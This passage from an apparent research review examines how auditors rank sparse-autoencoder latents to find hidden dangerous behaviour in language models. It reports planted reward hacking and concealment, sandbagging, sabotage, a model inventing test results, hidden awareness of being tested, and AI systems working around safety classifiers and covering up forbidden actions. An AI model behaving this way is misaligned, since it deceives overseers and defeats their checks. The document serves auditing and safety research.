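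The scores are also less trustworthy for rare latents because the tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Suppose a label correctly classifies 90% of each. If the latent is active in 1% of real passages, about one in 12 passages that match the label will activate it. If it is active in 0.01%, only about one in 1,100 will. The label scores 90% on the test in both cases, even though it is far too broad for the rarer latent.

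Searching the labels also leaves a long list. Li and colleagues had a language model read the labels of 129,130 latents and mark those related to safety. It marked 11,470, or 9%, which would take 574 hours to read at three minutes each. An auditor with 100 hours could read 2,000 of them. If one latent is dangerous and has an 80% chance of being marked, an auditor who reads 2,000 marked latents at random has a 14% chance of finding it, compared with 1.5% for 2,000 chosen at random from the whole dictionary.

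Label search is therefore a good first filter for dangers that show up in labels, but the auditor still needs to order the latents it marks. One option is to sort them by Li and colleagues' score, which doesn't push rare latents to the bottom. Of the 8,718 marked latents that fired on their main set of safety prompts, 86% had a positive score. A positive score alone would be a much looser filter, because marked latents made up only 14% of the 54,390 latents that had one.

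## Audits of models with planted behaviours

To score a shortlist of latents, a researcher has to know which latent was dangerous, and nobody knows this for an ordinary model. Some researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model and check whether auditors who don't know what it is find it. This is the closest method so far to a direct test of a ranking, although most of these audits test a whole set of tools rather than the ranking alone.

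### Planting a behaviour and scoring the search

A planted behaviour should appear in the intended circumstances and nowhere else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, check this with pairs of prompts. One of their models favours diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, so they compare its answers to medical questions that say the patient is a woman with its answers to the same questions without that detail. The biased answer should be common in the first set and rare in the second. The model also must not disclose the behaviour, because an auditor could otherwise find it just by asking.

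In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. They then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams detected the objective. The team that found it quickly with an SAE, described in *The Geometry of Concepts*, drew its list of latents from prompts it had chosen itself. It also needed the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The exercise shows that latents can lead people to a hidden objective, but it involved only one model and four teams and does not show whether examining the latents in another order would have been faster. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that language-model agents have since uncovered the same model's goal on their own.

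That exercise included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include some. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests. The team could also add distracting habits, such as double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly, having flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagging model. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew the answers, and found no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result.

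Sabotage is easier to catch when the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three overt saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

### The models and the agent in AuditBench

AuditBench repeats the test on 56 models, which lets Sheshadri and colleagues compare tools. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

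The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker method that taught it to imitate evasive answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The combinations produced four versions of each behaviour. Before this training against confession, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught from conversations on about 9%. After the stronger method, both rates were around 2% or lower.

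The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it gets one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. The audit succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model in each of 13 configurations, or 11,648 in all.

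The SAE tool gives the agent a fixed list. To build it, the tool runs the target on 50 general investigative prompts and takes the activations at layer 50. At every token it keeps the 50 most active latents and looks up their written labels. A language model then discards latents whose labels describe syntax or other low-level patterns. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how well the latents at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4. The researchers chose that cutoff after trying several values on 12 of the models, because lower values let in too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

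This ranking is by size and is redone at each token. For a 40-token prompt, the tool starts with $50 \times 40 \times 50 = 100{,}000$ entries, so what the agent sees depends heavily on the filters.

### Results with and without the SAE tool

The most successful tools examine only the target model's outputs. They use a second language model to write many varied inputs for the target and return all the responses, an arrangement Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding. The target may have to continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer whose first words the tool has chosen (prefilling).

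| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. On average, the five tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

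SAEs had their clearest success on a target that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool helped because its list contained latents about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed up with questions on policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 audits of the same target with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

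In another audit, the agents failed even though the SAE tool listed a relevant latent. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The tool showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found that agents underuse good tools, follow false leads from noisy ones, and struggle to get from evidence to the right hypothesis. A better agent might narrow the gap. Still, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that current tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains.

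The agent's mistakes explain only some of the failures. No tool that reads or alters activations helped to expose the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The agent did find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two versions when the target had to write the user's messages, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The SAE tool's 50 general prompts were unlikely to bring out the behaviour, so a latent tied to it may never have fired. The tool's dictionary also came from the original Llama model, so it might have no latent for a feature that first appeared when the researchers planted the behaviour.

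AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against reading latents in order. It tested only one order, by size on general prompts, with one agent and one dictionary. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and ten guesses per audit is generous. It does show that an auditor given a relevant latent can still fail to identify the behaviour.

### Ranking by change

The largest latents at a token are often ones that any version of the model would activate there. An auditor who also has an earlier version can subtract them out:

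$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is latent $i$'s average activation, computed on the same prompts before and after further training. Four hypothetical latents illustrate the difference this makes; their ranks are in parentheses.

| Invented latent | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of an answer | 4.00 | 4.02 (1) | 0.02 (3) |
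| Formatting of lists | 1.50 | 1.60 (2) | 0.10 (2) |
| Cruel character speaking | 0.01 | 0.31 (3) | 0.30 (1) |
| Secret phrase, absent from the prompts | 0 | 0 (4) | 0 (4) |

Ranking latents by change moves the cruel character up from its place in the ranking by size, where it sits below two harmless latents. Ranking by change does not help find the secret phrase, and it still favours large latents, since a rise from 4.00 to 4.50 would rank above the cruel character's thirtyfold rise.

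*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) applied this ranking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer to turn malicious on unrelated subjects. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents to compare the model's activations on 44 questions before and after such training. They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models, though they report that one model is enough to find the most relevant latents.

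They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents that had risen most, about one in 2,100. For the 40 with the strongest effect, they found the greatest steering strength that kept the answers coherent, then selected the ten that most increased misalignment. Subtracting these latents also reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. The table lists the ten in the researchers' order. The last column comes from a second ranking, which used 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 questions.

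| Latent | Rank by change, 44 questions | Rank by change, fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
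| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four strongest latents are all in the first 89 places. Reading those 89 would take about four and a half hours at three minutes per latent. A random sample of 89 latents would include one of the four about once in 5,900 attempts. No other ranking of a full dictionary discussed so far has put known causes of harmful behaviour so near the top. The researchers steered with only the first 1,000 latents, so these figures don't cover causes ranked below that.

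The last column matters more for an unknown fault, because the 44 questions were already known to bring out misalignment and an auditor looking for something new has no such set. With the fine-tuning data alone, the four strongest latents still rank between 45 and 73. The auditor would need that data and both versions of the model, but no description of the fault. They would then have to recognise a label such as "sarcastic advice" as a sign of danger, since a steering test works only if someone knows which behaviour to score.

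A latent's activation can also rise before the model's behaviour changes. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

### Latents that fall

The table leaves out latents whose activity went down. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* repeats the experiment with the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest drop was normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply, and steering with it produced answers that had the tone of clear, neutral advice. It was the only latent in the group that, when added back, brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. Subtracting latents like this one from the original model had only a limited effect, so they seem to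 protect against misalignment more than their absence causes it.

An auditor who sorts latents by increase would find this one last, after two million others. Sorting by the absolute size of the change takes no extra work and would bring it near the top.

### Order within the shortlist

A latent that ranks high by change is worth testing, but its exact rank may not matter much. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four openly available models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel. For each of three fields, they took the 200 latents that had risen most. Most were unrelated to alignment and concerned matters such as conversation structure. They picked about 30 latents per model by their labels and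 steered with them. A fifth of these made an aligned model misbehave, and a latent's rank by change did not correlate with how well it steered.

Labels did much better than rank inside the shortlist. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200.

| Model | Average misalignment, chosen by label | Average misalignment, random from the top 200 |
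|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Ranking by change may still be useful. The comparison included only latents from the top 200 by change, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. Nobody steered with lower-ranked latents, so we can't tell how much selecting the top 200 helped. The results do suggest taking the top few hundred latents by change, then using their labels to choose which to test.

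The strongest single latent in the study belongs to Gemma 3 27B and responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" version of itself. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Its dictionary appears to be one of the nested ones in Gemma Scope 2, so ranking by change can be roughly compared with a trained order. Ranking by change put the latent among the first 200. In the dictionary, it is number 16,410 of about 262,000. If the numbers follow the nested groups, it lies in the first 7%, but an auditor reading from the top would still need about 820 hours to reach it.

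### Change compared with cause

Training changes many latents that have no part in the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by a gradient estimate of their effect on particular answers. They collect prompts to which one model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one. For each answer, with $g$ the gradient of the loss on that answer, $a$ the activation on the prompt and $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, latent $i$ scores

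$$\delta_i = -\,(g^\top d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)^\top d_i\bigr)$$

The score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average. A latent's rank depends on its score for the bad answer minus its score for the good one. For example, a formatting latent might score 0.40 on the bad answer and 0.39 on the good one, a difference of 0.01, while a cruelty latent might score 0.30 and 0.05, a difference of 0.25.

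The researchers compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by change, for a misaligned model and for one that approved too readily of users' beliefs. In both models, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same latent, associated with outrage and provocation, ranked first by attribution in both models and was the strongest of all the tested latents at inducing either behaviour. Ranking by estimated causal effect can therefore put the best candidate first, using only one version of the model. However, it needs dozens of examples of the bad behaviour, so it suits only known faults.

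An auditor who checks only the latents already confirmed to cause a fault could miss its return through others. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) shortlisted latents by how much they changed, kept those that could both cause and repair misalignment, and penalised any growth in them during fine-tuning. This cut emergent misalignment by about 93% across six fields. With longer training, the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers.

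A ranking can find a planted behaviour only if the dictionary has a latent for it. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models together, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the crosscoder for differences between the models. It found latents that could steer the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, while earlier designs found them in at most six. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead trains a new SAE on whatever a shared dictionary fails to reconstruct. The researchers planted objectives such as promoting an invented brand of mousse, then ranked the new latents by how much more they fired on conversations that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. The planted objective's latent came first in all six runs, but the task was easy because the conversations already mentioned the mousse.

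### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

These high ranks may be largely due to how researchers plant behaviours. Training a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 models with planted behaviours to those of the original models on the first five tokens of random web pages. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at identifying details. Almost any ranking of such a model's features by how much they changed should therefore place features related to the planted subject near the top. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed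 most of these differences, but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

Careless planting can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, which reads likely words directly from a middle layer. It revealed the quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Models trained on preferences between pairs of answers stayed closer to the original than models trained to copy answers did. Nobody has run the same check on SAE rankings, so it is uncertain whether careless planting makes them look better or worse than they are.

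Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call their case "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew the misbehaviour, could easily reproduce and grade it, and compared models across a short, narrow stretch of training in which the misbehaviour was one of the largest changes. A full training run changes far more, so thousands of harmless differences could rank above a dangerous one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect that ranking features by how much they changed will find fewer real causes after broader training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

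OpenAI's less artificial experiments gave mixed results. The toxic persona latent became more active in a model trained to cheat on real coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, even though some of those models also gave misaligned replies. The researchers think those replies had a different cause, because they came with incoherence. If so, an auditor who looked only for the latent from the planted case would have missed them.

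## Audits of released models

Auditors of released models have no list of known problems to compare their findings with, so the evidence consists of what they chose to read, what they found and how they checked it. Much of this evidence comes from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a new model.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) ranks latents by how much their average activation rose between an early version of the model and the final one. The auditors trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that it worked about as well at other points in training. They then ran several sets of prompts through both versions and listed the ten latents that rose most for each set. Four of the sets were meant to elicit misbehavior.

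The dictionary has more than a million latents, since one is numbered 1,016,802, so a top ten covers at most one in 100,000 of them. Latents for fake or artificial material ranked high on the four tempting sets. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | General temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
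| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

These four latents fill 10 of the 40 places. Latents for formatting, code and business documents fill about half of the others, and a latent for sexual roleplay ranked first for financial crime. The four lists contain about 26 different latents, which someone could read in under an hour and a half at three minutes each. The researchers took their candidates from the ranking but used the labels to decide which to pursue.

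The results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. On random chat questions, the top ten latents were nearly all markers of conversation format, such as the colon after "Human". On ordinary documents, hardly any latents changed. An auditor who compared the two versions only on general text would have missed the main finding, that the model had come to represent test scenarios more strongly as artificial.

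The researchers already had reason to suspect this, because the model was also saying more often that it was being tested. The ranking added evidence from the prompts alone. On the general temptations, they measured activations before the model wrote anything, so its own remarks about tests could not have caused the rise.

They then steered against these latents and others they had found by different means. The model often became more willing to help with misuse and to go along with leading scenarios, although the effect varied with the latent and the scenario. In one test, the unaltered model refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". When they suppressed the latent for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. But no suppressed version misbehaved more than the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

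The latents explain much less of the model's natural behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 answers that the early version gave to 100 of the tempting prompts. Among answers that did not mention a test, the four latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned.

Anthropic also listed the latents that fell most. On the tempting prompts, these included one for harmful, "mystical" AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets both declines as signs of better alignment. On questions about the model's opinions, a latent for AI self-reflection fell most, which may mean that training made the model less inclined to reflect on itself.

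### From ranked latents to written descriptions

For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic again trained an SAE but selected latents by gradient attribution. This method favours latents that affect the output over those that merely have large activations, but the auditor has to choose which output to explain. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, lists latent labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor".

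Anthropic's more recent audits rely on written descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward readable or true descriptions, but the researchers found the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

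Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and independent methods supported this interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version to answer English questions in other languages. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that had the descriptions outperformed agents with other tools, whereas agents with the SAE tool in AuditBench did not.

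The descriptions may share a weakness with dictionaries ordered by reconstruction, which rank a feature low if it changes the activation only slightly. A description is short, and the reward favours mentioning whatever helps most to rebuild the activation, so the description can omit such a feature.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes an audit that used no ranked list of latents. Behaviour monitors had flagged worrying transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model. A Claude-based agent then looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

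Some of these findings are easier to check than others. In one coding session, the model claimed that its new strategy for a game had won in test runs, while the descriptions indicated that it was making the result up. The transcript confirms this, because the model could not run code. In another case, the model gave sound advice to a simulated user who had become dependent on it, while the descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise. Nobody had mentioned grading, and the only outside support is that the model considered much later, in its visible reasoning, whether the scenario was a test. Anthropic does not report using steering to confirm either reading, and concludes that none of the findings indicates a significant alignment problem.

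Later audits, using other tools, also found the awareness of being tested that the top latents in the Sonnet 4.5 lists had pointed to. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. That awareness affected how the model presented its work but not the code.

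### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now builds production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

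The change partly reflects what safety staff now need to know. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, as Lindsey puts it. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to that thinking. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

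An investigator who starts from an incident knows which passage to examine, so the size of the dictionary hardly matters. A ranked list is meant for an auditor who has no incident to start from, so the change of priorities isn't evidence that ranked lists fail at that task. It does weaken the case for building them. If nobody can obtain a complete list of features, the highest-ranked features are only the most important of those a dictionary happened to learn.

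Even with written descriptions of activations, auditors still have to select which transcripts to examine, because a busy service produces far more activations than anyone could have described and then read. In the Mythos 5.1 audit, auditors relied on monitors of outward behaviour to select transcripts, which would miss a dangerous feature that had not yet affected that behaviour.

Other new tools also work without a dictionary. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers by averaging, over many tokens, how small changes in an activation affect what comes later. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards groups whose readouts are poor. This version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but discarding noisy groups could also remove an unusual case that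 an auditor wants to see.

### Comparing a model with a reference panel

Auditors who use feature dictionaries normally have to train and label a new one for each model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, published in July 2026, reduces this work by sharing one dictionary across models. Its 65,536 latents jointly represent the activations of four models, with a separate decoder for each. To audit a fifth model, the researchers keep the latents and their labels and fit only a new decoder, which shows how strongly the model uses each known latent. They then train a second SAE on what the first dictionary fails to reconstruct, so the new latents represent what the four reference models do not account for.

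The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, using versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo as the panel. The shared dictionary left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, compared with 53% when Qwen was itself on a panel. The researchers ranked the second SAE's 6,723 working latents by how differently they fired on 96 political transcripts and 96 others. This brought up a cluster about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights.

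They then suppressed a direction built from this cluster while Qwen was writing. Refusals fell from 100% to 64% on one set of political prompts, and the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42% on another. Answers to 100 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and cooking stayed essentially the same.

These controls show that the model could still do unrelated tasks, but not whether the direction represents this particular framing or politics in general. The researchers found no political prompts on which Qwen was neutral to begin with. The result also depends on the panel of four reference models, which all come from Western developers. If the panel had included models more like Qwen, the cluster might have ended up in the shared dictionary. Similarly, a fault that every reference model shares would look normal.

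In the Mistral tests, the method ranked the planted objective's latent first, while the best related latent ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. This advantage was small in practice, because an auditor with time to check 100 latents would have reached a relevant one with any of the three.

### Reading the output matrix by strength

Another method, from May 2026, needs no dictionary and no text. At the last step, a language model multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give each token in its vocabulary a score. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, splits this matrix into directions by singular value decomposition:

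$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W h = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i^\top h)\,u_i$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction in activation space, $u_i$ lists how much that direction raises or lowers each token's score, and $s_i$ is its strength, with the strongest first. For every $k$, the first $k$ terms approximate $W$ with the lowest squared error possible with $k$ such terms. The order is therefore perfectly nested, and reading the terms in order closely resembles the ordered audit.

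Miyashita read the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions in three models. This covered 600 tokens per model and 1% to 2% of each model's directions. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, punctuation and common words score highest on the strongest direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the highest scores on the strongest direction go to English spellings with the long "s" that printers used before the nineteenth century. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens for the most coherent directions are Korean characters.

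Several of Qwen's first 30 directions also contain words that Miyashita considers ethically unsuitable for publication. They appear both before and after instruction training, which suggests they come from the original training data. A related score computed from the same matrix picked out a well-known faulty token in GPT-OSS-120B, which serves as a check on the wider approach.

Offensive words are weak evidence of dangerous behaviour, as is a feature for fraud. You can't tell from the matrix alone how often the model's activations point along a direction. A large $s_i$ can also mislead, because a direction that raises all tokens' scores equally does not change the probabilities.

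The procedure also skips one end of each direction, since the published code lists tokens only from the positive end. Which end counts as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives the same matrix. An auditor could read the other end as well, which would add 600 tokens per model.

### The order in released dictionaries

None of the audits above selected latents by their position in a nested dictionary, although Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection includes such dictionaries. Vetter and colleagues' study of misaligned models came closest. It apparently used one of these dictionaries but ranked latents by how much they changed.

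A latent placed at random would appear as early as the strongest one, the "evil" assistant latent, about 6% of the time. This is weak support for the trained order, partly because it is a single case. Ranking by change also favours latents with large activations, and nested training tends to put those early, so the two orders would partly agree even if neither were related to danger.

Researchers could run a better test without a new dictionary. They would collect every latent in these dictionaries that steering has shown to cause harmful behaviour and look up each one's position in the order. To keep the test fair, they would have to find those latents by a method that does not favour large activations.

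### The case for broad coverage

Some researchers still expect to examine nearly everything in a model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too soon. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive values and one for negative values. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and the researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

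Cammarata thinks many neurons that appear to mix meanings have branched out from one meaning into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If this is right, superposition is less of an obstacle than most researchers have assumed, and auditors can study the network itself instead of an approximate dictionary.

Two studies from November 2026 support parts of this view. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both in the context of the password-cracking program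 John the Ripper and in that of the authorship of the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John", so searching the descriptions for that name would miss it.

Reading neurons would remove one cause of missed features, because the list of neurons is complete and no dictionary has to learn them. But in a model with a million neurons, reading 2–4% of the two million poles would still mean reading 40,000 to 80,000 of them, and AI agents would have to do most of the reading. A dangerous behaviour could also depend on many neurons that look harmless individually.

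The choice of text also remains a problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in reply to Goodfire, that what researchers find depends on the prompts they examine, whereas a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in new situations. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises the average loss by only 2.9%, but the average could rise that little even if the model completely lost a rare behaviour.

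Connections between components are harder to interpret than the components themselves. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a large weight can join two components that never act together on real text, as a side effect of packing many features into limited space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused over millions of tokens. An auditor who finds an unused connection can't tell from those tokens whether it is a harmless side effect or part of a response to a rare trigger.

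### What a clean result is worth

The Sonnet 4.5 audit found no latents for deception or secrecy, and Anthropic warns that this does not rule out deception. The top-ten list would look the same if a deception latent had ranked eleventh, if the dictionary had never learned one, or if the model had no such feature. Steering can't distinguish these cases because it tests only latents that someone has already chosen.

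How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on the audit's detection rate $d$, the chance that it would find a dangerous feature if there were one. If the auditor starts with a probability $\pi$ that the model has such a feature, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous feature, and an audit would detect that feature with probability $d$. A clean result lowers the 10% to 2.2% if $d$ is 80%, but only to 8.2% if $d$ is 20%. Measuring $d$ requires models whose dangerous features are known, so auditors have to estimate it from planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

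Monitoring a model in use can later expose some behaviours that an audit missed. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, which Anthropic estimates happens in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But monitoring can catch a behaviour only after it has happened, and only if the monitor recognises it.

Two independent audits of the same model would give a rough estimate of how many harmful latents both missed. Suppose one finds 10 harmful latents, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second audit found 40% of the first audit's latents. If it found the same share of all harmful latents, there are about 20, of which the two audits missed about 6. Audits that share a dictionary or a set of prompts are likely to miss the same latents, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate also excludes features that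 have no latent in either dictionary.
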